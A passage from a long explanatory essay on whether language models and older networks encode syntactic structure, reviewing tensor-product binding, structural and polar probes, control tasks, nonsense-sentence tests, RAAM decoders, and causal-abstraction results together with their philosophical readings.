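- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann, since Ann loves ale in the first text.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself.

In texts with 20 groups of three items each, position determined the answer for groups near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. A description combining all three had 95% agreement with the models' predictions. DISCOVER's lists had at most five nouns, so its success with positional roles may not extend to long lists.

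In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that a single token can carry information about two people. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. A probe applied to the full stops in one character's description could read both that character's trait and the previous character's. The two traits were represented in largely separate directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots. The model used the slot for the previous character to answer questions such as who came after Alice, but not to answer whether anyone was tall, although that answer could be decoded from the slot.

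The pattern of similarities among the traits also differed between the slots, with a correlation of only 0.34 between the two patterns. In a plain tensor product, the pattern would be the same in both slots. The transformation W in DISCOVER can distort it, so the finding doesn't refute McCoy and colleagues' formula. But a good fit to only 15 traits would be weak evidence for the formula unless it also predicted traits left out of the fitting.

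Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences that seem to require two bindings at one token, such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks", and then asked what Bob prepares. Open models performed near chance, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer such questions. So a decoder may be able to extract two complete clauses from a full stop even if the model can't make full use of both.

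Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained linear probes to tell which of two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, performed an action. The probes were right 97.5–98.9% of the time in three models when using the activations at the end of a sentence. Accuracy fell to about 28%, below chance, on pairs of nouns absent from the probe's training. At the noun's own token, it was 59–64%.

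The poor transfer is compatible with reusable roles, because tensor products could produce it too. The matrix for "John loves Mary" minus the matrix for "Mary loves John" has rows (0, 2) and (0, −4), which is the difference between the two names multiplied by the difference between the two roles. The difference between the names changes with the pair, so there is no reason to expect a probe trained on John and Mary to work on another pair. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance result to their probing set-up.

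Dawlah and colleagues were mainly concerned with a small part of the activations whose directions correspond to individual words. Probes could hardly read roles from that part, so a monitor that lists the words active there could miss who is doing what to whom. Removing that part disrupted role binding in only one of the three models. They also tried to change the binding by pushing activations along a role direction, but this had no more effect than control edits. However, a separate check of their editing method failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) notes a related risk, that edits based on average differences may underestimate binding that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces.

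### Are trained networks approximately symbolic?

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists think that successful networks allow cognitive science to do without symbols, except as a rough description. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, is the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice only approximate them.

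McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, favour limitivism. They argue that symbols can't be eliminated from an account of GPT-OSS, because precise edits to its symbolic structure change its answers as predicted. But a true symbol system would respond correctly to every such edit, and GPT-OSS did so for about 90%. They also cite the full stops, where the decoder did better with exact tensor products than with the real vectors.

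Their case against eliminativism is strong for the tasks they studied, since a merely rough description would be unlikely to predict what happens when "polite" changes roles. Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, held in 2025 that symbols describe the problems that minds and networks solve, while the processes that solve them are non-symbolic. The 2026 paper's claim is bolder because it gives symbols a part in the internal processing as well.

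The case against implementationalism is weaker. An edit may fail because GPT-OSS departs from symbolic structure or because the researchers chose the wrong roles, and the average of 0.903 doesn't distinguish these causes. McCoy and colleagues also don't specify which limit they mean, such as unlimited training, a larger network or the absence of noise. If noise is the only obstacle, an implementationalist can reply that a computer with occasional hardware faults still implements its program. But even a perfect fit would not mean that GPT-OSS has classical constituents, because the parts of a tensor product need not be separately present.

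McCoy and colleagues suggest that the departures from exact structure may be useful, perhaps because they let a network combine rules with the fuzzier patterns of ordinary language. If so, replacing a model's vectors with exact tensor products should make the model worse at tasks that depend on those patterns. The six GPT-OSS tasks can't test this prediction, because rules alone are enough to solve them.

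## Probes that report syntactic structure

McCoy and colleagues found that word positions describe a full stop's vector better than grammatical roles do. But a transformer also has a vector for every word, and the relations between those vectors might encode the sentence's grammar. Researchers use probes to check whether they do.

Their target is usually a dependency tree, which links each word to its head, the word it depends on. In "John really loves Mary", "loves" is the head of the other three words. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path from one to the other:

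| | John | really | loves | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| really | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| loves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These distances differ from how far apart the words are in the sentence. "John" is next to "really" but two links away from it in the tree, and it is one link from "loves" even though another word comes between them. You can reconstruct the tree from the table by joining the words at distance 1.

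### How a structural probe works

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed that a network might store this table as distances between its word vectors. The vectors also have to encode much else, such as meaning and spelling, so the probe first applies a linear map B that keeps only the relevant directions. It then predicts the tree distance between words i and j as:

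d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' vectors at one layer, and the double bars stand for length. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers run sentences with known trees through the network and record the word vectors.
2. Training adjusts B until the squared distances are as close as possible to the tree distances, for every pair of words in every sentence. The network itself does not change.
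3. For a new sentence, the researchers compute all the distances and join the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance.
4. The score is the percentage of links in the linguists' tree that the probe's tree also contains.

A perfect map for the example could put "loves" at (0, 0, 0), "John" at (1, 0, 0), "really" at (0, 1, 0) and "Mary" at (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from "loves" to each of the others is 1, and the squared distance between any two of the others is 1 + 1 = 2, as in the table. Unsquared distances could not match the table, because "loves" would have to lie halfway between "John" and "Mary" and halfway between "John" and "really", which would put "Mary" and "really" at the same point.

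Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, another language model from 2018, on newspaper sentences. The probe found 82.5% of the links with the best layer of the larger BERT and 77.0% with ELMo. Simply linking each word to the next one found 48.9% of them. The best baseline, which passed simple word vectors through an untrained network layer, reached 59.8%. Accuracy stopped improving once the map kept 64 or 128 dimensions out of about a thousand.

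Distances don't show which of two linked words is the head. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning trained another map, under which a vector's squared length matches the word's depth in the tree. With BERT, this map identified the top word of the tree in about 90% of sentences.

Reviewers pointed out that a probe could simply predict each word's head. Hewitt and Manning replied that they wanted a stricter test, in which every pair of words has to be the right distance apart in the geometry. They conceded that a more powerful probe would almost certainly find more of the links.

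### Adding the type of each link

"Mary really loves John" and "John really loves Mary" have the same distances, and both names have the same depth in both sentences, so a structural probe can't show who loves whom.

Missing labels can matter even when the tree is correct. In *Representations of Syntax [MASK] Useful*, Lepori, Linzen and McCoy (2020) built a network that combined word vectors according to a sentence's true dependency tree, but without labels on the links. The network had to decide whether a hidden verb was singular or plural. It did well on natural sentences but performed at chance on constructed ones such as "The fern near the sad teachers hates the singer", where the choice of words doesn't indicate which noun is the subject.

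The polar probe supplies the missing labels. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) trained a single map so that the distance between two words shows whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other shows the type of link. Training pushes links of the same type, such as subject links, to be parallel, and links of different types to be at right angles.

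In the example, the direction from "loves" to "John" is (1, 0, 0), and the direction from "loves" to "Mary" is (0, 0, 1). The direction from "John" to "loves" is (−1, 0, 0), so the sign shows which word is the head. If (1, 0, 0) is the direction for subjects and (0, 0, 1) is the direction for objects, then in "Mary really loves John", "Mary" is at (1, 0, 0) and "John" is at (0, 0, 1).

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the polar probe on 11,827 English sentences from blogs, emails, reviews and similar sources, using BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured how often the directions of two links of the same type were better aligned than those of two links of different types. The polar probe scored 95%, the raw activations 80%, the structural probe 74%, and a polar probe trained on a network with random weights 50%, which is chance. The raw activations probably do well because nouns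 and verbs already form separate clusters.

A stricter score counts a link only if the probe gets both words, the direction and the type right. At layer 16, the best layer in all three models, this score was 70.2% for BERT, 62.9% for Llama and 60.6% for Mistral. Despite these errors, the geometry was consistent across contexts. The words of "The book fascinates my teacher" had almost the same layout when "that the boy reads" came after "book".

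Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, have since applied the method to situations described in text, such as family trees, metro maps and groups of people who follow or help each other. Each text gave the facts in random order and then listed all the names in a fixed order. The probe read the vectors from this list, so the distance between words could not reveal the answer. In the middle layers of a Llama 3 model, the predicted distances correlated with the true ones at about 0.80 for situations the probe had not trained on. For types of relation, the correlation was 0.50–0.70. Both were near zero in an untrained copy of the model. The code degrades as situations grow. Adding two names cut the score for relation types by more than half for metro maps and for who follows or helps whom.

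### Control tasks: does the probe do the work?

A probe is a trained model, so it might succeed by learning grammar itself instead of finding it in the network's vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by giving probes a meaningless task with the same form as the real one. For parts of speech, they assigned each vocabulary word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. For dependency links, they randomly chose whether each word would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe can learn these tasks only by memorising each word's assignment.

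They called the difference between the real score and the control score the probe's selectivity. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

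The probe with a hidden layer learned random links slightly better than real ones. It could therefore have memorised a great deal, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, although this doesn't prove that it solved that task by memorising. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity for parts of speech to 16.6 and hardly changed the accuracy.

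Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored slightly higher on accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

This criticism applies less to structural and polar probes. They have to fit every sentence with one linear map, and they do much worse on untrained networks, where a probe that had learned grammar by itself should still succeed. In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) add a check that, in its basic form, trains no probe. They count the fragments that two sentences' trees share to measure how similar the trees are, then test whether sentences with similar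 trees also have similar vectors. They report that BERT encodes substantially more syntax than random models, most of it in the middle layers.

### Nonsense sentences: does the probe rely on meaning?

Word meanings often reveal a sentence's grammar. Someone who knew only that a sentence contained "dog", "ate" and "bone" could guess the subject. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this clue by replacing words in the test sentences with made-up ones, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The made-up words had ordinary English endings, so the syntax tree stayed the same. The probes were trained only on normal sentences.

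The score of one probe, a simple parser, fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although with BERT it stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used only isolated words and their positions. The structural probe had a smaller lead to begin with. Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and BERT's lead over a baseline that did not use the words at all shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to its neighbour.

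Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that such probes should not be used to support claims about syntax. The weakness may lie in the probes, which were never trained on nonsense, so they did not conclude that the models lack syntax. They also noted that an unlabelled tree carries little information. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without labels or directions, some much more common than others, but over a billion when labels and directions are included.

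Made-up words lack meaning, but they are also absent from the language model's training data. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, therefore used real words in absurd combinations, like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". They replaced each content word in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian sentences with another that occurs elsewhere in the same grammatical context. Annotators judged 78% of the resulting English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method.

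Arps and colleagues used a probe that predicts labelled, directed trees. With a multilingual version of BERT, the probe's score fell by 3.1 points (Russian) to 8.3 points (Arabic). In English it fell from 67.9% to 63.8%. With mGPT, which has access only to the words before the current one, it fell by 6.0 to 13.5 points. Because the probe kept most of its performance, they concluded that it learns syntax independently of meaning.

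This is a good reply to the objection that probes mainly detect meaning, but a probe could still use information about which roles a word usually has, because any word that replaces an object has also been an object somewhere in the corpus. When Arps and colleagues matched replacements only by part of speech, the probe did worse. Some of the drop may be because these sentences were less grammatical, but the vectors may also encode familiar pairings of word and role better than unfamiliar ones, as the errors with "hedgehog" on COGS suggested.

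### Long links and nearby nouns

Grammatically linked words are often close together, which gives a probe another shortcut. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested for this shortcut with sentences such as "The cat quickly and silently walks", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on this link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb misled the probe. For links ten levels deep in a tree, the probe did no better than the raw activations.

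The predictability of the words made little difference, which supports Arps and colleagues. The polar probe also handled distance better than the structural probe did, perhaps because it had to learn the types of links as well as whether they existed.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports similar limits. Probes do worse on links between distant words and on relations whose head words are more varied. The paper treats the effect of variety as a measure of how far language models fall short of abstract grammar. A model that represented "object of" in the same way for every verb should not show this effect. But the result comes from a probe, and one linear map might fit a varied set of words less well even if the model handles them all correctly.

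### Does the network use the tree?

In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt warns that a probe reveals whether a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it. The syntax trees used to train the probe also come from linguists, not from the network. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a structural probe on dependency trees and then uses its distances to look for phases, which are units from a different theory of grammar. Success with either theory would not show which units, if any, the network uses.

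Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, edited individual units to test what a network uses for grammar. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its pre-activation, then passes the sum through a function. Older functions turned every negative sum into 0. Most current models use functions that let some negative values through, but researchers have tended to treat these values as unimportant.

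In each layer, Kong and colleagues picked the 1% of units whose pre-activations departed most from a bell curve. Such units respond very differently to similar inputs. They then set these units' negative pre-activations to 0 and left everything else alone. One grammar test, TSE, asks a model to prefer the grammatical sentence in pairs that differ, for example, in whether the verb agrees with its subject. Chance is 50%. Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows:

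- No change: 84.4%
- Edit to the selected 1% of units: 55.2%
- Same edit to a random 1%: 84.1%
- Same edit to the 40% of units closest to a bell curve: 85.9%

The last edit is the most important control, because it harmed the model's general ability to predict text about as much as the edit to the selected units did. It also raised the error rate on eight tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the selected units. General damage to the model therefore does not fully explain the loss of grammar.

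The size of the effect varies a lot across tests and models. On BLiMP, a broader grammar test, Llama's score fell only from 81.2% to 77.5%. In Qwen3 8B, the same edit reduced the TSE score from 84.8% to 78.6%, and the contrast with other abilities was less clear.

This experiment establishes that the model depends on particular activity to get grammar right, which no probe can do. But it doesn't show that the activity encodes a tree. In a smaller model, one of the units that Kong and colleagues examined separates "for" from "the", and the edit in Llama mainly disrupted predictions of small grammatical words and punctuation. A network that confused prepositions with articles would make grammatical mistakes whether or not it represented trees.

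To test whether a model uses the tree, researchers would have to edit the geometry that the probe finds. For example, in "The mouse by the cats moves", they could shift the vectors so that "cats" has the subject's position relative to the verb, then check whether the model prefers "move" to "moves". Diego-Simón and colleagues came close to this for described situations in their 2026 polar probe study. They added a relation's direction to the vector of the correct answer, or subtracted it, and report that this shifted the model's predictions. The model is therefore sensitive to that direction, but it might not use distances between entities to work out its answers. McCoy and colleagues' edits to "polite" and "popular" remain better evidence that a model uses grammatical roles, because the researchers predicted a specific new sentence.

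### What "the model represents syntax" can mean

The evidence supports the view that a simple, fixed rule can recover most grammatical links from the word vectors, and that training put this information there. Word order and word meaning explain part of the probes' success, but not all of it. There is not yet good evidence that the model builds a syntactic tree and uses it.

The geometry doesn't contain a sentence's phrases either. A dependency tree has a point for each word but none for "loves Mary", so a reader would have to assemble that phrase from the links. The idealised coordinates don't even identify John, because any subject of "loves" sits at (1, 0, 0). The word's identity has to come from other directions in its vector.

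John's vector therefore combines a name and a role, roughly by addition. Adding names and roles failed when one vector had to encode the whole sentence, but it works here because "John" and "Mary" each have their own vector. The probes thus find structure among words that are still represented separately. They rely on distances between words, which a single vector doesn't have, so they can't show how a full stop's vector or a RAAM code encodes a sentence's structure.

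The links are encoded only as distances and directions, with no separate tokens, but they can still be real structure. The written sentence "John loves Mary" has no separate mark for "subject of" either. Readers get that relation from the word order, provided they know what the order means.

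## Does the structure depend on the network that reads it?

Someone who doesn't know English can't find the subject of "John loves Mary" by examining the ink. A vector also needs a reader, such as a probe, a RAAM's decoder or the next layer of a language model, so its structure might belong to the reader. Whether a vector has John as its subject could depend on the vector's coordinates, on the decoder that reads it, or on the operations that a network's architecture allows.

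### Changing the coordinates

The tensor product code for "John loves Mary" had rows (3, 1) and (4, −2), which make the list (3, 1, 4, −2). Replacing the two numbers in each row with their sum and their difference gives (4, 2, 2, 6). Every number has changed, but the original numbers are easy to recover.

In the old coordinates, half the sum of each row gave John's vector, (2, 1). In the new ones, half the first number and half the third give the same vector. Both calculations are weighted sums. If a weighted sum recovers the subject, a different weighted sum will recover it after any invertible linear map, meaning one that another linear map can undo.

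Claims about particular units no longer hold after the change. Every number in the old list depended on both names, but in the new list the first and third numbers depend only on John and the other two only on Mary. Angles and lengths also change unless the map is a rotation or reflection, so the similarity between two feature directions depends partly on the coordinates. A structural probe avoids this problem because it applies its own linear map before measuring distances, and that map can reverse the change.

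A real network's coordinates are not always arbitrary, however. Each nonlinear unit transforms its own activation separately, so mixing the activations before that step generally changes what the network computes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) distinguish three hypotheses about where networks encode information: in individual units, in linear subspaces that may cut across units, or in nonlinear subspaces. They describe the evidence that units have a special role as mostly indirect, such as unusually large activations concentrated in single units.

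### Changing the decoder

Suppose a second network has the same vectors for names but uses (1, 0) for the subject role and (0, 1) for the object role. It reads the subject from the first column of a matrix and the object from the second. From the first network's code for "John loves Mary", it gets (3, 4) as the subject, which is John plus Mary, and (1, −2) as the object, which is John minus Mary. Neither vector stands for a name. A translator could fix this for every sentence by replacing the first column with half the sum of the two columns and the second with half their difference.

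Each RAAM starts from random weights, and its encoder and decoder then adapt to each other, so nothing pushes separately trained RAAMs towards the same code. Without a translation, one RAAM's vector would be little better than noise to another's decoder. The code also depends on the training examples. Niklasson and Boden (1999), in *Content, Context and Connectionist Networks*, conclude that the weights that operate on a representation can be used to define its content. They cite Palmer's 1978 definition, on which a representation contains only the information that some operation can obtain from it.

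Their simplest example has two input units and one output unit, with weights of −3.7 and 9.4 and a constant of −3.2. An input of (0.5, 0.7) gives a total of 1.53, which is positive, so the network puts the input in one category. A network with the opposite weights would put it in the other.

In a larger example, Niklasson and Boden trained one RAAM on facts such as "Ernie is a sparrow" and "Tweety is a penguin", and trained a second network to infer that sparrows can fly and penguins can't. The second network then gave the right answers for Ernie and Tweety, although its training had not included them. This worked because the RAAM had put the codes for penguins in one region of the space, and the second network's weights divided that space in nearly the right place, though it would have classified some possible new penguins as able to fly.

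Palmer's definition explains well what a network can do with a code, but it misses a difference between codes that exists before anyone builds a translator. One simple translation lets the second network read all the tensor products in the example. If the codes were arbitrary numbers from a phrase book, the translator would need a separate entry for every sentence.

### Changing the architecture

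Some kinds of network can't use a given structure, whatever their weights. Blank and colleagues trained a network to detect sentences whose subject and object were the same. With tensor products, the codes for "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary" add up to the same total as the codes for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A network that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs therefore can't score both matching sentences above both of the others. A network that can recover the two names and compare them can do the task.

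In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory describes this kind of dependence by distinguishing medium from format. The medium covers every way a representation can vary, and the format covers only those that the system's operations are sensitive to. For example, if every later layer first rescaled a vector to a standard length, the vector's original length would belong to the medium but not to the format.

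Mallory argues that transformers are powerful because attention computes dot products between vectors, which makes the relations between those vectors available to later steps. A recurrent network compresses its input into a single vector and has no built-in operation for comparing the vectors of separate words. The tree distances that structural probes find could therefore be part of a transformer's format, but only if its attention heads use them.

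In a related distinction, Mallory calls a representation analogue if its structure mirrors something in the world, and structural only if the system also computes with the relations involved. Corey Maley argues that the two are the same. Mallory concedes that the mirroring need not be one-to-one, since two vectors may represent the same thing, but keeps the distinction because a medium can gain dimensions without gaining operations that use them. Mallory is right to keep it, because in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment, a transformer's activations contained variables that researchers could decode but that the transformer did not use on new problems.

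Architecture sets limits, but it doesn't determine what a network learns, as Li and Webb's results on role tracking showed.

### Is the syntax in the decoder?

A sceptic could argue from these kinds of dependence that a RAAM's syntax may be in its decoder, and that the code is just a label. No part of the code is the word "John", which appears only when the decoder's weights act on the code. A phrase-book machine can also turn an arbitrary number into a structured sentence, and there the structure is plainly in the book.

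But ordinary computers, the standard example of a classical system, also need readers. Many store "John" as four bytes with the values 74, 111, 104 and 110. These spell a name only for a program that treats them as letters. A program that treats the same four bytes as one whole number gets 1,248,815,214.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) note in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that when a word processor scatters a sentence across memory, even someone with a full list of the memory's contents would struggle to find it. Anyone who accepts that a computer's symbols have syntax can't reject a network's syntax merely because it takes a decoder to find it.

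This argument from parity leaves two differences. First, as Ramsey and colleagues point out, someone who knew enough about the word processor could erase one stored sentence without affecting the others. It is less clear that a network allows this. Second, a computer can decode any typed sentence with one short table of letters, while a network's decoder might be supplying most of the structure itself.

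### Can superposed items act separately?

Erasing one item is hard if the same units or weights store everything. Van Gelder's thesis *Distributed Representation* calls this semantic superposition and describes it as the essence of distributed representation. *Distributed vs. local representation* gives the standard example, in which a single set of connection weights represents many associations between inputs and outputs. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* argues, however, that superposition doesn't always distinguish connectionist representations from classical ones, for example when collections of features represent concepts.

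Ramsey and colleagues argue that no item in such a store has its own causal role. They contrast this with the everyday view of beliefs as "functionally discrete", meaning that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and that one belief can affect behaviour while others stay idle. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did.

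Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They then trained another network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two sets of weights differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference represented the extra fact. Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether one stored fact contributed to a particular answer. They conclude that if networks like these are the best account of human memory, then beliefs, as we ordinarily understand them, do not exist.

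The comparison of weights is weak evidence because it depends on how the hidden units are numbered. Renumbering the four units, along with their connections, can produce 24 different lists of weights without changing the network's behavior. Two networks could therefore differ in nearly every weight and still store their facts in the same way.

Superposed items can also have separate effects. Suppose two input units connect to two output units, with weights given by the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, −2). The input (½, ½) then produces John's vector, and (½, −½) produces Mary's. Every weight helps to store both associations. Subtracting John's matrix, which has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), changes all four weights. The first input now produces (0, 0), but the second still produces (1, 3), so the network has lost only John's association, much as Henry forgot only the keys.

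There is even a fact about which item was active, because Mary's share of the weights contributes exactly zero when the original network produces John's vector.

Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden code with discrete items would seriously undermine their argument, but they ask critics to show that such a code is likely. The four-weight example shows only that one is possible, because the example is linear and its two inputs are at right angles, and neither is true of their network.

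They also reject the idea that a belief is the pattern of activation on the hidden units when the network receives a statement, because such patterns don't last for years, as beliefs do. They don't think a belief could be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern either, because the network's disposition to react to one statement can't be separated from its dispositions to react to others.

The complaint about duration does not apply to vectors for the sentence a network is currently processing. For these vectors, McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS are good evidence of separate effects, because the researchers could usually move one word to a new role without changing the rest of the sentence.

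### A language of thought without digits

Symbols in a computer are also digital, and Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, uses this property to distinguish classical from nonclassical systems. He holds that any language of thought needs constituents that serve as subjects and predicates and combine into sentences, and computations that respect their meanings. The representations in a classical language of thought are strings of digits. Each digit is a state of one of finitely many types that the system can reliably tell apart, and the digits in a string have a definite order. A nonclassical language of thought lacks digits but is otherwise language-like. Piccinini points out that language itself need not be digitally encoded, since people can write it in cursive.

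A tensor product is nondigital by this definition even when its entries are whole numbers, because it adds John's and Mary's contributions together instead of putting them in a string. A RAAM's output can be digital if a final step replaces each approximate word with the nearest known one. A language model also takes in and produces discrete tokens, so it could be digital in its input and output but nonclassical in between.

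Piccinini argues that evidence about the brain rules out the classical version. Researchers often analyse a computing system in terms of its task, its algorithm and its hardware, but Piccinini thinks this omits the architecture, meaning components such as processors and memory and how they are organised. An algorithm needs an architecture that can run it, and the architecture needs suitable hardware. Evidence about neurons is therefore relevant to which representations a brain can use, not just to how the brain implements a theory that psychologists have already established.

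Two readers of the essay objected that graded, noisy neurons might together form a digital "virtual machine". Piccinini replies that a virtual machine is a program stored in a digital memory whose contents are found by address, so the readers are assuming the architecture in dispute.

This counts against virtual machines in the programmer's sense, but the objection doesn't need stored programs. A computer's logic gates are made of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, and the gates are digital because the circuit drives each voltage towards one of two levels. Groups of neurons could in principle do something similar. Piccinini's stronger reason is empirical, namely that neural representations are typically graded.

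How much a reader has to do also depends on whether the code is digital or graded. A digital code has finitely many types of digit, so a short table can specify how to read every string. A graded vector has no such table, so researchers have to decide how complicated a reader they will accept.

### What happens if any reader will do

Sutter and colleagues investigated this problem for a method called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The usual version works as follows:

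1. Researchers specify an algorithm with intermediate values, such as whether two items are equal.
2. They train an invertible "alignment map" that converts the network's activations into new coordinates, with a separate block of numbers for each intermediate value.
3. They run the network on one input, replace a block with the corresponding block from another input, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
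4. They check whether its output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement.

The method seems more demanding than a probe, because the network itself has to respond to the edit. But Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for every algorithm that solves the task and every network that meets five conditions:

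- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Because no two inputs share a vector, the map can identify the input from its vector and look up the algorithm's values for it. After an edit, it can look up a vector that makes the network give the required answer. The algorithm is then in the map, even though the edits work perfectly.

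The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson hoped that networks could have structured representations without strict rules governing how one representation leads to another. In *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, Aizawa (1994) argued that a network's weights, together with an interpretation of its activation patterns, already determine such rules. A trained network's weights are fixed, so its rules depend on the interpretation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that the choice of rules means little if every interpretation is acceptable.

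They also found that such maps can be learned. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on stories like the one about Mary and John that GPT-2 completed with "Mary". The algorithm's one intermediate value was whether the names followed the pattern ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary) or ABAB. With a powerful nonlinear map, the edits worked perfectly even on untrained models with random weights.

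The largest model tested had 410 million parameters and began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. The most complex map was almost perfect throughout training, including before the model began to learn the task. Simpler nonlinear maps became perfect only as training advanced, and linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

In another experiment, a small network received four items and had to detect when the first two and the last two either both matched or both differed. Linear maps manipulated the intermediate values much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps this difference disappeared, so even a claim about where a network computes something can depend on the kind of map used to read it.

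These results weaken the case for treating a successful edit as proof of structure, but some edits are still more informative than others. Restricting the map to linear functions removes most of its ability to act as a lookup table, and in the Pythia experiment the linear maps' success rose with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear encoding, but they could not justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes outperformed the model on the task, so they may have learned part of it themselves. The restriction can also hide real structure, because networks seem to encode some concepts nonlinearly.

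Requiring the learned map to work on new material is another useful restriction. The learned maps worked on new stories with familiar names, but the edits mostly failed when the stories used names absent from the maps' training. Comparing the network with an untrained one also helps, for the same reason that control tasks help with probes.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. This is a problem for any single cut-off, but it matters less if the evidence comes from several tests that a phrase book would fail in different ways.

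### Tests for structure that the reader did not supply

Four tests follow from these arguments:

- The original network uses the structure. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, require a representation to guide a system's later processing as well as carry information. They add a check on errors. If a model wrongly follows a singular subject with a plural verb, a probe should read the subject as plural, and changing that reading to singular should correct the verb.
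- A simple map recovers it. Otherwise the map may be the phrase book.
- It extends to unseen combinations. A reader that has learned "John" as a subject and "Mary" as an object should also be able to read a code with the names swapped.
- It survives a change of decoder. A separately trained reader should find the same parts, or a simple translation should make one network's codes readable by another.

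No single test is enough. The untrained Pythia models passed the editing test when the map was powerful enough, but they would fail if researchers also required the map to be linear or to work on new names.

Chalmers's RAAM for active and passive sentences does fairly well. Its decoder uses the structure, but this is unsurprising because the decoder was trained together with the encoder. Balogh's edits are better evidence, since he could change a word by changing the code directly. The decoder's map is also simple, because it applies the same weighted sums and squashing function at each branching point.

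The evidence from unseen combinations is mixed. The RAAM that Chalmers trained on fewer sentences handled most of the new ones, but some of that generality came from his word codes. The same doubt applies to the logical formulas in Niklasson and van Gelder's *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?* (1994). Niklasson and Boden report that a separate network gave symbols of the same type similar codes, and Hadley therefore classed the result as borderline.

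Chalmers's transformation network provides some evidence that the structure does not depend on a particular decoder, since the network had its own weights and still generalised to new codes. But the RAAM's decoder was still needed to turn the network's outputs into words.

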